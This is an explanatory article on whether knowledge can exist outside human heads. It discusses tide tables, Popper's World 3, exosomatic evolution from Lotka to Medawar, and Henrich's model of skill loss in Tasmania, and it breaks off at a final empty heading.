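# Exosomatic Evolution and External Symbols: Does Human Knowledge Reside in Artifacts or in Heads?

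## What does it mean to say that knowledge lies outside the head?

Exosomatic knowledge is knowledge held outside the human body, in books, tables, instruments and other artifacts. Philosophers disagree about whether such knowledge strictly exists, since they usually treat knowing as something that only people, and perhaps animals, do. The American philosopher Charles Peirce, the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper and the American engineer Douglas Engelbart all held that artifacts play a large part in human thought. Their views bear on the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of mind and the question of what computers are for.

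A tide table is a convenient case to begin with. It lists the times and heights of high and low water at a port, some fourteen hundred of them a year where the tide rises twice a day, and no sailor memorises it. The United States Coast Survey first published such tables in 1853, according to NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency that later inherited the work. Until 1884 its staff worked out the predictions from auxiliary tables and curves. From 1885 they used a machine, from 1912 a second machine with the nickname "Old Brass Brains", and from 1966 digital computers. The machines served what NOAA's *History of Tidal Analysis and Prediction* calls the harmonic method, which treats the tide at a port as a sum of simple waves. The height of the water at time t is

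h(t) = h₀ + A₁ cos(a₁t − κ₁) + A₂ cos(a₂t − κ₂) + …

where h₀ is the mean level and the speeds a₁, a₂ and so on come from the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The amplitudes A and the lags κ come from past measurements at that port.

Suppose the table gives 9.14 for high water at Boston on some morning next March. Who knows this? The sailor has not looked yet. When the brass machine was in use, a clerk presumably read the figure, passed it on and forgot it by the afternoon. The Survey's staff knew how to run the machine and trusted its output, but they did not thereby know the time of a particular tide. Today there may not even be a clerk, because NOAA stopped producing printed annual tables in 2020 and its website generates predictions on request for more than 3,000 places. Hardly anyone would say that the table or the server literally knows the time, and the usual philosophical account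 of knowledge explains why.

### Knowledge as a state of a person

On that account, knowledge is a relation between a person and a proposition, which is what a clause like "that high water falls at 9.14" expresses. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Ichikawa and Steup 2026), an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out its three conditions. A person knows a proposition exactly when it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who calls tails for no reason and turns out to be right did not know how the coin would land.

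Few philosophers now think that the three conditions are enough for knowledge. Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963, but the Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described a similar case in about 770, in which people looking for water see a mirage, walk to the spot and happen to find water there under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was justified and true, but they did not know it. Ichikawa and Steup call the account's supposedly long history a "convenient fiction", since its twentieth-century attackers were the first to spell it out. These objections do not support the claim that a tide table contains knowledge, because most parties to the dispute agree that each condition is necessary and argue about what else knowledge requires.

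The table meets the truth condition well enough. Its entry for Boston may be true, although a storm can upset it, because the predictions leave out storm surge. The entry also has excellent support in years of measurements. But the table does not believe that high water falls at 9.14. It is not sure of it or committed to it, and it will not be surprised if the harbour is empty at a quarter past nine. Where there is no belief, there is nothing for the measurements to justify. So a book can record knowledge, in the sense that somebody who knew a thing wrote it down and a reader can come to know it in turn, but the book has no knowledge of its own. (A machine-made table is an odd sort of record even so. Perhaps nobody knew the entry for that March morning before the press printed it.)

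Relaxing the conditions does not obviously change the result. Some philosophers recognise a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief, as when a teacher asks how many pupils know the capital of Austria, but that sense still requires a believer. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that a person can know something without believing it. In his example, Albert thinks he is guessing at dates in English history but gets most of them right, because he once learned them and never forgot. If Radford is right, knowledge does not require belief, but the knower is still Albert and not his old schoolbook. Externalists hold that facts outside a person can help to justify that person's beliefs. An externalist might say that the sailor's belief about the tide is justified because tide tables are in fact reliable. On that view, part of the justification is outside the sailor's head, but the belief is still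 in it.

In *The Necessity of Exosomatic Knowledge for Civilization*, Ray Scott Percival (2012) draws the more radical conclusion that so much knowledge now exists outside minds that the usual account, which locates it inside them, is no longer relevant. A defender of that account can reply that it was only ever about what it means for a person to know something, so libraries are not a counterexample. To judge between these views, we have to ask which kind of knowledge is at issue.

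### Knowing that, knowing how, and what someone knows

Knowing that high water is at 9.14 is propositional knowledge, or knowing-that. Knowing how to bring a boat in over a sandbar on a falling tide seems to be a different kind of knowledge. Pavese (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Knowledge How*, reviews a long argument about whether it is. Pavese also mentions acquaintance, which is how one knows a friend or, one might add, a harbour.

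In the standard example, an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil believes it and so knows a proposition about how to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who started the modern debate in the 1940s, held that knowing-how is a distinct kind of knowledge, and that knowing facts, however many, does not amount to it. His opponents, the intellectualists, answer that the good swimmer does know a proposition, but grasps it in a practical way that the pupil does not. Critics find the idea of a practical grasp obscure.

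The dispute matters less for books than one might expect. If Ryle is right, a swimming manual does not carry knowledge of how to swim; if the intellectualists are right, it may carry the proposition but not the practical grasp of it that a swimmer needs. Ryle made a similar point about reasoning, adapting a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too but still cannot see that the conclusion follows, and more sentences of the same sort will not help. Ryle concluded that to know a rule of inference is to be able to do something. Some intellectualists reply that such a student never really understood the premises. Even on their view, though, a page of rules, like the explanatory notes at the front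 of a tide table, is useful only to someone who can already follow rules.

The content of knowledge differs from both knowing-that and knowing-how. If two sailors know that high water falls at 9.14, their states of knowing are separate and begin and end at different times, but what they know is the same. The printed entry also expresses this content, and so would a French translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes Popper's description of content in this sense as "that which remains invariant in a reasonably good translation". Contents can contradict one another, and one can follow from another whether or not anybody has noticed.

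The word "knowledge" can mean either a person's state of knowing or the content that is known. When we say that someone's knowledge of tides is patchy or fading, we are describing a state of that person, whereas the knowledge in a library is content. Popper called the content of formulated theories objective knowledge, and he included theories that may well turn out to be false, since he thought that all scientific knowledge is conjecture. His use of the word therefore drops both the belief and the truth that the usual account of knowledge requires. Some of the dispute about whether books contain knowledge is about which use of the word to adopt, but it is not clear that all of it is.

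### Outside the body

The word "exosomatic" originally referred to instruments. In *Technology and Evolution*, the biologist Peter Medawar credits it to the actuary and demographer Alfred Lotka, who wanted a name for things that are not parts of the body but work with it as if they were. Microscopes and radio telescopes extend the senses in this way, and hammers and cars extend the limbs. Organs that the body grows for itself, such as eyes and hands, are endosomatic. Medawar illustrates the idea with an observation by the surgeon Wilfrid Trotter, who said that a surgeon using a probe feels the touch at the probe's tip rather than in the fingers holding it.

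Popper (1972), in *Objective Knowledge*, extended Lotka's term "exosomatic" to myths, ideas and scientific theories, which he called "exosomatic artefacts" and compared to tools. But a theory, unlike a hammer, has no obvious location, and what lies outside the body is a printed copy of it. "Outside the head" is also broader than "outside the body", since someone who counts on their fingers is using something outside the head that is still part of the body, or endosomatic. This difference can be ignored for pages, notations and machines, which are most of the cases that matter here.

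### Three claims

People who say that knowledge lies outside the head may have any of three claims in mind.

The *dependence claim* is that people could not think or know certain things without external artifacts. For example, NOAA writes that without a machine, the harmonic method of predicting tides "would involve too much labor to be of practical service". The strength of the claim depends on what "could not" means. A clerk with unlimited patience could add up the cosines by hand, so the machine was necessary only in practice. But the clerk would want pencil and paper, which are also artifacts. Engelbart argued more generally in his *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* that memory and visualization are too limited for most real problems, so people have to set out the concepts as symbols that they can see and rearrange.

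The *extension claim* is that some external artifacts are parts of a person's mind, not just aids to it. The standard example is Otto, an imaginary man with a failing memory. In Harry Halpin's retelling, Otto can find his way to the Museum of Modern Art only with the help of a notebook. According to the extension claim, the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and it is part of his mind as their memories are part of theirs.

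The *independence claim* is that knowledge can exist without anyone knowing or believing it. Tide tables are again a modest example. Many small harbours have not been measured for long enough to have their own harmonic constants, so the tables give a correction to the times at a larger port nearby. A reader finds the time of high water at such a harbour by adding the correction to the larger port's time for that day. Until someone does this, the time may be in nobody's mind, although the table already determines it. Whether this counts as knowledge is disputed. If "knowledge" means a person's justified true belief, then knowledge that nobody has is a contradiction. A defender of the independence claim must therefore use "knowledge" to mean content, and show that content can count as knowledge without a knower.

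Inferring one of these claims from another is an easy mistake. Nobody could know what the far side of the Moon looks like without spacecraft, and nobody could think without oxygen, but no one concludes that spacecraft or oxygen are part of the mind. The step from dependence to extension requires a further premise about what makes a thing part of a mind, for instance that it is enough for the thing to do what a memory does.

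Knowledge can depend on artifacts without existing independently of people. Imagine a town where every discovery requires instruments, people read and believe every result, and they burn each page before its last reader dies. The townspeople would need their artifacts to make discoveries, but all the knowledge in the town would still be in someone's head.

The extension claim, if anything, counts against the independence claim. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then Otto knows the museum's address even while the notebook is shut. The knower now includes the notebook, but the knowledge still requires a knower. Suppose that Otto dies and the notebook goes into a drawer. Someone who fully accepts the extension claim about the living Otto can still deny that there is any knowledge in the drawer.

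These gaps affect what counts as evidence for each claim. An experiment in which people reason badly without pencil and paper supports the dependence claim, but it provides little evidence for or against the other two.

### Peirce, Popper and Engelbart

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) was an American logician and philosopher who worked for some thirty years as a scientist at the Coast Survey, which published the tide tables. He held that thoughts are signs and that thinking relies on external things to carry signs, such as ink, paper and mathematical notation. He mainly supports the dependence claim, but he comes close to the extension claim when he places his "faculty of discussion" partly in his inkstand.

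The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) is the main defender of the independence claim. He argued that knowledge in the objective sense is knowledge "without a knowing subject", and he assigned it to a realm of products of the human mind that he called World 3.

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, best known for the computer mouse, though the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Vision for Humanity* says that technology was not the main focus of his research. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) described his aim as increasing people's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He supports the dependence claim and draws a practical conclusion from it, that if thinking depends on the means of handling symbols, better means should improve it.

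In the 1990s, the philosopher Peter Skagestad compared Peirce's inkstand with Popper's exosomatic organs and Engelbart's symbols in *Peirce, Virtuality, and Semiotic*. He found in Peirce the most promising philosophical basis for Engelbart's project. In his account, the three men have mostly the dependence claim in common.

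## In what sense do tools and books evolve?

Popper took both the word "exosomatic" and an argument for the dependence claim from biology. Other animals adapt mainly by changing their bodies, whereas people adapt mainly by making things, so a human being without artifacts would be rather like an animal without some of its organs. Popper and Medawar also thought that the things people make evolve. Whether they do depends on how much of the theory of natural selection applies to artifacts such as microscopes and books.

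### From Lotka to Popper

Other writers agree with Medawar that the word is Lotka's, but they date it differently. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, in *Bioeconomía* (2017), a Spanish version of an older essay, cites a 1945 article by Lotka. *Infrasomatization, the Datanthropocene and the Negantropic University* (2018) cites a work of 1925, and Mayumi (2009) cites a book of 1956. The 1956 book is a retitled reprint of Lotka's *Elements of Physical Biology* (1925), which leaves 1925 and 1945 as the possible dates. The idea seems to date from 1925 and the name from 1945. Lotka already treated instruments as artificial additions to the senses and limbs in the 1925 book. In the 1945 article he wrote that one might call their development exosomatic evolution, which suggests that he was introducing the term.

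Lotka conceived of evolution as a redistribution of matter within a system of living species and inorganic materials, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lotka, Alfred J*. He had reason to include tools in this system, since a plough affects how a species lives just as a claw does. Bobulescu (2015), in *From Lotka's biophysics to Georgescu-Roegen's bioeconomics*, accordingly takes exosomatic evolution to be Lotka's term for economic activity as a continuation of biological processes.

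Medawar argues that the two kinds of organ differ most importantly in how the instructions for making them reach the next generation. DNA carries the instructions for a kidney, while people teach each other to make shoes by showing, telling and writing, and can also hand on the shoes themselves. Since other animals also use tools, he suggests that the distinctively human achievement was explaining to somebody else how to make a wheel, more than inventing it.

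Popper gave his own version in a 1965 lecture, *Of Clouds and Clocks*. He said that animals evolve largely by changing their organs or behaviour, although some also build things, such as birds' nests and beavers' dams. People have made spectacles and microscopes instead of growing better eyes, and cars instead of growing faster legs. He was most interested in paper, pens, printing presses and libraries, which people have made instead of growing better memories and brains. The comparison shows that a library does some of what a larger memory would do, but not that libraries and memories develop in the same way.

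### Problems, theories and errors

To describe how theories develop, Popper used a four-part schema:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem, TT is a tentative theory that might solve it, EE is the attempt to find and eliminate errors in the theory, and P₂ is the new problem that this criticism reveals. When several theories compete, each has a separate line from P₁ to its own new problem.

The history of tidal theory fits the schema well. P₁ was the question of why the sea rises and falls, in most places twice a day. Galileo proposed in 1632 that the Earth's rotation and its motion round the Sun combine to speed up and slow down the water once a day, so that it sloshes in its basin. Newton proposed in 1687 that the Moon pulls more strongly on the Earth's near side than on its far side, which raises a bulge of water on both sides.

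Galileo's theory did badly under criticism. It predicts only one high water a day, unless one uses the shape of each sea to explain the second, and it doesn't explain why high water comes about fifty minutes later each day, as the Moon does. Newton's theory explains both the second high water and the delay. But in its simplest form, which assumes the water is always in balance with the pull, it predicts a tide of less than a metre in the open ocean, while the usual range at Boston is nearly three metres. It also predicts high water when the Moon is highest, but at many ports it comes hours later. This raised a new problem, P₂: how does water move through real ocean basins while the Moon and Sun keep pulling on it? Laplace took this up in the 1770s and treated the tides as waves, and the harmonic method behind the tide tables grew out of his work.

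Popper judged progress by the distance between the old problem (P₁) and the new one (P₂). If P₂ only restates P₁, the theory has shifted the difficulty without resolving it. Newton's theory did very well by this standard because it led from the question of why the sea rises to the study of waves in basins, which nobody asking the first question would have expected.

Popper applied the same schema to living things. A species that solves the problem of producing offspring may face a new problem, that parents and offspring suffocate one another, and may then evolve a way of scattering the young. But organisms and theorists run different risks when they are wrong. In *Of Clouds and Clocks* Popper compares Einstein with an amoeba. Both proceed by trial and error, but the amoeba's attempted solution is part of its body or behaviour, so a bad one may kill it. Einstein can write his solution down,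 look for mistakes and drop it if he finds one. As Popper put it, in science "we get our hypotheses to die for us" (quoted in Grigoriev, 2008, *Objectivity of Knowledge and Autonomy of the Cultural World*).

This is possible because a stated theory is separate from the person who states it. Anyone can derive a consequence from it and compare that with measurements, such as tide gauge readings, including people who dislike the author or live a century later. The Inquisition put Galileo under house arrest for the rest of his life because the book that contained his theory of the tides argued that the Earth moves. His punishment had no bearing on whether his theory of the tides was right, and the theory failed because the tides do not behave as it requires.

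Strictly speaking, language is enough for this kind of elimination, since people can argue about a theory that nobody has written down. Writing keeps the wording fixed while critics work through it, and it lets them check calculations too long to do in the head. It also makes elimination less final than death. A refuted theory stays on the shelf, where somebody may revive it, but an extinct species does not come back. (Popper also held that theories are real objects in their own right, members of World 3, but the argument about elimination does not need this.)

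### What varies, what people copy and what selects

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit the variations, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Medawar finds something similar in machines. He says aircraft began with a birdlike shape and became more fishlike, for much the same reasons of fluid dynamics that shaped fish. Jets then largely replaced propeller aircraft, much as a successful variety spreads through a population. Designs vary, engineers copy the ones that worked, and customers choose among those that can fly.

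It is less clear what corresponds to inheritance. Aircraft do not produce other aircraft. An apprentice potter may copy the finished pot or the master's movements, and the results can be quite different. Books seem a better case, because a scribe or printer can copy a text letter by letter without understanding it. Mistakes pass into later copies, and scholars use shared mistakes to work out the family tree of a set of manuscripts, much as biologists infer descent from shared mutations.

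Copying errors in living things usually do harm but occasionally produce an improvement, whereas a scribe's errors hardly ever improve a theory. The theory of tides improved because readers understood what Newton had written, found fault with it and wrote something different. Copying a book and improving its ideas are mostly separate activities, and only the copying closely resembles heredity.

Selection by people also differs from natural selection because people choose with purposes in mind, as a breeder does with pigeons. Those purposes need not include truth or even usefulness. A printer, for example, may reissue a bad almanac for years because it sells.

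### Foresight, teaching and borrowing

Georgescu-Roegen compared innovations in tools with mutations and remarked that both seem to occur without any regularity. But mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas when an aircraft's wing fails, an engineer works on the wing rather than making random changes to the aircraft.

*Popper's Darwinian Analogy* (Nanay, 2011) shows from Popper's books and letters that he changed his mind about whether scientific conjectures are random. Until the 1960s he assumed that mutations are random and inferred that conjectures are too. Then colleagues, above all the philosopher Imre Lakatos, argued that objections to a research programme influence the theories that its members propose next. Popper conceded in a footnote to *Of Clouds and Clocks* that trials are not completely random, because an organism learns from its mistakes. To keep the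 analogy with evolution, he began to look for ways in which biological variation might also be less than random. One result was a hypothesis about two kinds of genes under different kinds of selection, which biologists rejected. He repeated it in *Of Clouds and Clocks*, and Medawar advised him against publishing the lecture.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who gave evolutionary epistemology its name, had a better defence. He argued that the variations need only be *blind*, which means that whoever produces them does not already know which will succeed. They need not be random. One of his examples was a ship that uses radar to find rocks in fog instead of running into them. The search is still blind, because the beam sweeps in every direction whether or not there is a rock there, but it is much less dangerous. Campbell thought that sight, memory and thought similarly substitute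 for riskier trials. He held that any guidance a search has comes from earlier blind trials and the selection of those that worked.

Campbell is surely right that a search for something new must go beyond what the searcher knows. But this is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open how well the searcher's existing knowledge guides the search. If an engineer's calculations rule out all but two wing designs, they explain much more of the final shape than the test that chooses between the two. Campbell would answer that the calculations themselves came from earlier trial and error. Perhaps they did, but it is hard to see how anyone could show this for all the mathematics involved.

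People also pass on what they have learned during their lives. Medawar observes that a blacksmith cannot pass on strong arms to his children by heredity, but he can teach them the trade, and then they will develop strong arms too. Medawar calls this inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquired. It makes change much faster, but selection can still act on the results. For example, a pilot who finds a shoal can mark it on a chart, but other pilots may still prefer a different chart.

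Borrowing between lineages is a bigger problem for the picture of an evolutionary tree. Bacteria often exchange genes with distant relatives, but animals rarely do. Toolmakers constantly borrow from other traditions. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that the baskets, cradles and clothing of Tierra del Fuego closely resembled those made all along the Chilean coast. A people who can borrow need not invent everything themselves, but they can only borrow while they stay in touch with their neighbours.

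Medawar also noted that exosomatic evolution is easily reversible. Genetic evolution hardly ever runs backwards, but people can lose everything they have built up through teaching and making things if one generation fails to pass it on.

### Skills held only in heads

Henrich, an anthropologist, worked out how such a loss could happen without anyone becoming less intelligent. Suppose N people, each with a skill level z, are learning to make fishing nets, and they all try to copy the most skilled net-maker. Most do worse than that person, and the most common shortfall is α. But their results vary with a spread of β, and occasionally someone does better through luck or experiment.

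Henrich assumes that the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β. On the other hand, the expert was better than the average of the old group, and with N people the expected difference is β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change in average skill from one round of learning to the next is this advantage minus the shortfall:

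Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill rises only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 5, skill declines when there are fewer than about 83 learners, and if it is 7, when there are fewer than about 616. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the threshold by about 2.7, so a large population can sustain much more difficult skills than a small one. The scatter helps because if all learners made the same mistake, learners in the next round would have nobody better to copy.

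In this model, nobody copies a skill exactly. Henrich concludes that culture can improve cumulatively without anything that replicates the way genes do. This answers one worry about inheritance, since apprentices' pots need only resemble the master's closely enough for selection to work.

### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The archaeological record suggests that some of the difference arose because the Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago.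 The stone tools improved a little over the same period.

There were perhaps 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. Leaving out children, and allowing for men and women doing different work, Henrich estimates about 1,000 learners for a given skill, or 800 without the old. If isolation had cut the number of learners from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with α/β of 8 would go from gaining 0.87β in each round to losing 0.52β. A skill with α/β of 5 would keep improving, but more slowly. So the model can explain why bone tools disappeared while stone tools got better. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, and he rejects an earlier archaeologist's talk of a "slow strangulation of the mind".

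Other archaeologists had argued that the Tasmanians gave up tools and practices that were not worth the trouble in their climate. For example, grease on the skin might keep out the cold better than clothing. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder but has similar resources, hunted with bows, nets and harpoons, made bone tools, and both greased their skin and wore sewn clothes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north. The evidence about fishing is less secure. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that the seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that his argument does not depend on fishing.

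The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the Tasmanian tools may have been adequate for the conditions. He argued that among hunter-gatherers in general, the complexity of tools depends more on the environment than on population size. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that models like Henrich's connect population with skill only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) extended the criticism to similar explanations for much earlier periods.

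The assumption that everyone can find and copy the best practitioner is strong. Henrich considers the case in which people do only a fraction p of their learning from the expert and the rest from their parents, and concludes that this slows the change without moving the threshold. But his equation has no copying loss between parent and child. If children lose as much in copying as other learners do, and the spread of skill stays at β, the loss applies to all learning while the advantage of copying an expert applies only to the fraction p. The model's figures therefore depend heavily on how people learn. With half of all learning from parents and α/β of 5, the threshold rises from 83 learners to about 6,900.

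A more basic difficulty is that Henrich had no measurements of α and β for any Tasmanian skill, and hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them. If the ratio of α to β is 7, the threshold is 616 learners, and if it is 8, the threshold is 1,674. His estimate of 800 to 1,000 learners falls between the two, so a fairly small error in the ratio would turn a predicted loss into a predicted gain. The model makes it plausible that isolation could destroy difficult skills, but it cannot establish that it did so in Tasmania.

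### What durable records would change

In Henrich's model each generation learns from living people, so a less skilled generation leaves its successors with a worse expert to copy. If the best net-maker instead writes a description as good as a demonstration, and it survives, learners will still fall short of it on average, by α − 0.577β. But the next generation can go back to the same description, so the loss does not accumulate.

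Improvement becomes easier too, because everyone who has ever worked from the description counts towards N. In a village with 100 learners per generation and a skill with α/β of 7, average skill falls by about 1.8β each generation if the learners learn only from one another. If they all work from the description, 700 people will have tried after seven generations, which is more than the threshold of 616, and the best of them can be expected to do better than the original net-maker. If somebody notices the improvement and writes a new description, the village can start again from a higher level.

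Real descriptions are seldom as good as demonstrations. A written account of net-making will probably leave out much that a learner could see by watching, which amounts to a larger α. A surviving net shows the finished knots but not how to tie them. The villagers also have to be able to read. Still, even a mediocre description limits how far the skill can decline, as long as people can use it.

A large population can get much the same protection without records. At the same level of difficulty, a thousand learners would keep improving their nets just by watching one another. So if the model is roughly right, it supports the dependence claim for difficult skills that few people practise, but not for every skill that people have written down.

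## Can there be knowledge that belongs to no knower?

A written theory, like a written description of net-making, can outlast its author and serve people the author never met. Popper went further. He held that the content of a theory is a real object, distinct from both the paper that carries it and anyone's thoughts about it, and that it counts as knowledge whether or not anybody knows it. In *Three Worlds*, a lecture at the University of Michigan, Popper (1978) defended this view against materialists and dualists.

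### Three worlds

Popper's World 1 contains physical things, including stones, stars, animals and radiation. World 2 contains mental states and processes, such as pains, perceptions and decisions. World 3 contains the products of the human mind, including languages, myths, scientific theories, symphonies, sculptures and aeroplanes. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper also recognises a narrower World 3 of problems, theories and critical arguments, and most of his reasoning concerns this version.

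Some things belong to two worlds at once. Michelangelo's *Dying Slave* is both a block of marble and a work of art. The division is clearer with books. Two editions of the Bible may differ in size, paper and type, but they are copies of one book if they have the same sentences in the same order. That book is distinct from any of the volumes, each of which Popper calls an embodiment of it. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is embodied in the composer's manuscript, printed scores, performances, recordings, and the memory traces in musicians' brains.

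So Popper distinguishes World 3 objects from their physical embodiments, which can be in books or in heads. A printed score and a memory trace in a conductor's brain both embody a symphony, but neither is the symphony itself. He was willing to call World 3 objects abstract and their embodiments concrete, but he also held that these abstract objects have effects, which most philosophers who believe in abstract objects deny.

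The materialist believes only in World 1, where the scores, recordings and brain traces exist, and treats talk of the symphony as a convenient way of referring to them. The dualist also believes in World 2, and adds that people travel miles to a concert for an experience, not a brain event. Popper thought dualism was the common-sense view. Neither of his opponents accepts that there is a symphony beyond its performances, its scores and what people feel when they hear it.

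### Thought processes and thought contents

Popper's case depends on the distinction between thinking and what someone thinks. The distinction applies within one person's life as well as between two sailors who know the same tide. In one of Popper's examples, Leonardo thinks on many occasions that people could make a machine to fly as birds do. Each occasion is a separate process of thinking with the same content.

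Ordinary words such as "belief" often refer to both a state of mind and its content. We describe a person's state of mind when we call a belief unshakeable, but its content when we call it false, because how strongly someone holds a belief doesn't make it false.

Popper raised a good objection to his own view. When someone recalls a portrait, we can distinguish the effort of recalling it from the picture that comes to mind, which is in a sense the content of the recalling but is surely mental. Two such pictures can be incompatible, if the sitter's hands are visible in one and not in the other. So perhaps contents, and conflicts between them, belong to World 2. Popper accepted that thinking has a content of this kind, but he distinguished the content as someone has grasped it from the content that was there to grasp. He had often believed that an idea was clear to him, then found when he tried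 to write it down that he had not yet grasped it.

This is convincing when the idea is already in print, since a reader can fail to fully understand what a book says, but less so when nobody has yet put the idea into words. Popper also says that we make a thought into a World 3 object by formulating it in language. If so, there may have been nothing definite for him to grasp until he had finished writing.

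Popper was not the first to draw the distinction. In 1837 the Bohemian philosopher Bernard Bolzano wrote of "statements in themselves", which can be true or false even if no one asserts them. The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1918 that thoughts, in the sense of contents, are neither physical things nor mental states and belong to a "third realm". Popper also credited Heinrich Gomperz, a philosopher he knew in Vienna, with distinguishing the two senses of "thought" ten years before Frege's essay.

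Frege held that thoughts are timeless. In his view, nobody made the thought that Pythagoras' theorem expresses, and people can only grasp it. Popper, by contrast, held that people created World 3, that it grew out of language and that it has a history. He said it is as real as a university or a police force. He could not see how eternal theories that we merely discovered could act on us when we could not act on them. He thought the timeless view rests on a confusion. It is a timeless fact that one theory contradicts another, but it does not follow that the theories are timeless. Similarly, people invented the bishop's diagonal move in chess, but they could not choose whether a piece that moves that way can reach a square of the other colour.

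### Four steps to World 3

Popper's main arguments build on one another, and one can set them out as follows.

1. Contents can contradict one another or follow from one another, and thought processes cannot. So contents are not thought processes.
2. A theory has consequences that its author never thought of. So its content is more than an aspect of the author's thinking.
3. People invented the number sequence, but they discovered that the primes never end. So a human product can have properties that nobody gave it and nobody can change.
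4. Theories change the physical world, and whatever can do that is real. So theories are real.

The point about contradiction seems right. One thought can cause or recall another, but my thinking cannot contradict yours, any more than my headache can contradict yours. When people say that Einstein contradicts Newton, they are talking about two theories. But this does not show that contents are additional things. One stone can be twice as heavy as another, yet few people would infer that the weights exist alongside the stones. The dualist can likewise treat contents as a means of sorting thoughts. Popper admitted that the Leonardo example leaves this possibility open, and he turned to Einstein to rule it out.

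Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Later that year he found that the equation E = mc² follows from it, which Popper thinks must have surprised him. The derivation is short. Take a body at rest that gives out two equal flashes of light in opposite directions, with a total energy E. According to special relativity, an observer who moves past at speed v will find that the flashes carry slightly more energy than this, namely E/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. Energy is conserved for this observer too, so the extra amount must come from the body's energy of motion, which falls by

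E/√(1 − v²/c²) − E ≈ ½(E/c²)v²

when v is small. The body has not changed speed, because the two flashes push it equally in opposite directions. Since energy of motion at low speeds is ½mv², its mass must have fallen by E/c².

On Popper's view, the equation was already part of the theory's content before Einstein derived it. It could not have been part of his thinking at that point, because he had not yet thought of it. The theory may also have consequences that nobody will ever think of.

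Besides special relativity, the derivation assumes that energy is conserved and uses the usual formula for kinetic energy. What follows from a theory therefore depends on which other assumptions one counts as part of it. But this does little harm to Popper's argument, because the equation followed from all these assumptions together before anyone had noticed.

The dualist can give a better reply, that the theory had this consequence only in the sense that anyone who reasoned correctly from its assumptions would arrive at E = mc². This is a claim about possible thinking, much as calling a glass fragile is a claim about possible breaking. Popper comes close to saying the same when he compares the theory to the content of "some possible as well as some actual thought processes". But people reason correctly here only if the conclusion really does follow, and whether it follows does not depend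 on anyone having drawn it. So the dualist has to accept that there are facts about what follows from what that hold whether or not anybody has thought about them, but does not have to accept the theory as a further object that contains its consequences.

### Inventing numbers and discovering primes

Popper's example of an object with no physical existence was the infinite sequence of natural numbers. Children learn to count by learning a rule for going from any number to the next. The rule never stops, so nothing physical can embody the whole sequence. People may have invented the rule, but they did not decide which numbers would be prime, or that there would be no largest prime. Euclid proved the latter. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list.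 For example, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 give 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

Popper calls World 3 partly autonomous because of cases like this, in which people make objects that then have consequences nobody intended. This describes mathematics persuasively and explains why mathematicians can feel that they both create and discover. It also answers the complaint that anything people have made up cannot be fully real. A bridge exists only because people intended to build it, but its designer can still be wrong about how much it will carry.

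Keeping both halves of the description is harder. Suppose two peoples who had never met each invented counting. They would find the same primes, and a translator could match their numerals. If content is what a good translation preserves, both peoples invented the same number sequence, so it came into existence twice, which is strange for something people make. Frege would deny that either invention brought it into existence.

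Grigoriev finds a similar tension in Popper's account of theories. If the undiscovered part of World 3 consists of the logical consequences of what people have already said, then it is fixed, and inquiry can only uncover it. But Popper insisted that World 3 is man-made and changing. He could answer that World 3 grows because people keep adding new theories, each with its own fixed consequences. People would still have no influence over the undiscovered consequences, which are the part he most needs to argue for autonomy.

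Popper also claimed that numbers act on the people who study them. Mathematicians investigate the number sequence, he said, as climbers explore Everest or biochemists study DNA. He compared the object of study to someone sitting for a portrait, who is comparatively passive but still has a causal influence on the investigator. The comparison fails to support that causal claim. A sitter affects the painter because light travels from the sitter's face to the painter's eye, and nothing similar travels from the primes to the mathematician. Numbers clearly do explain things. If a child keeps failing to arrange thirteen pebbles in several equal rows of more than one pebble each, the reason is that thirteen is prime. An account of only the child's hands and the pebbles would not tell us why every attempt fails. But the primeness of thirteen does not seem to be a cause in the way a gust of wind would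 be.

### Do theories act on matter?

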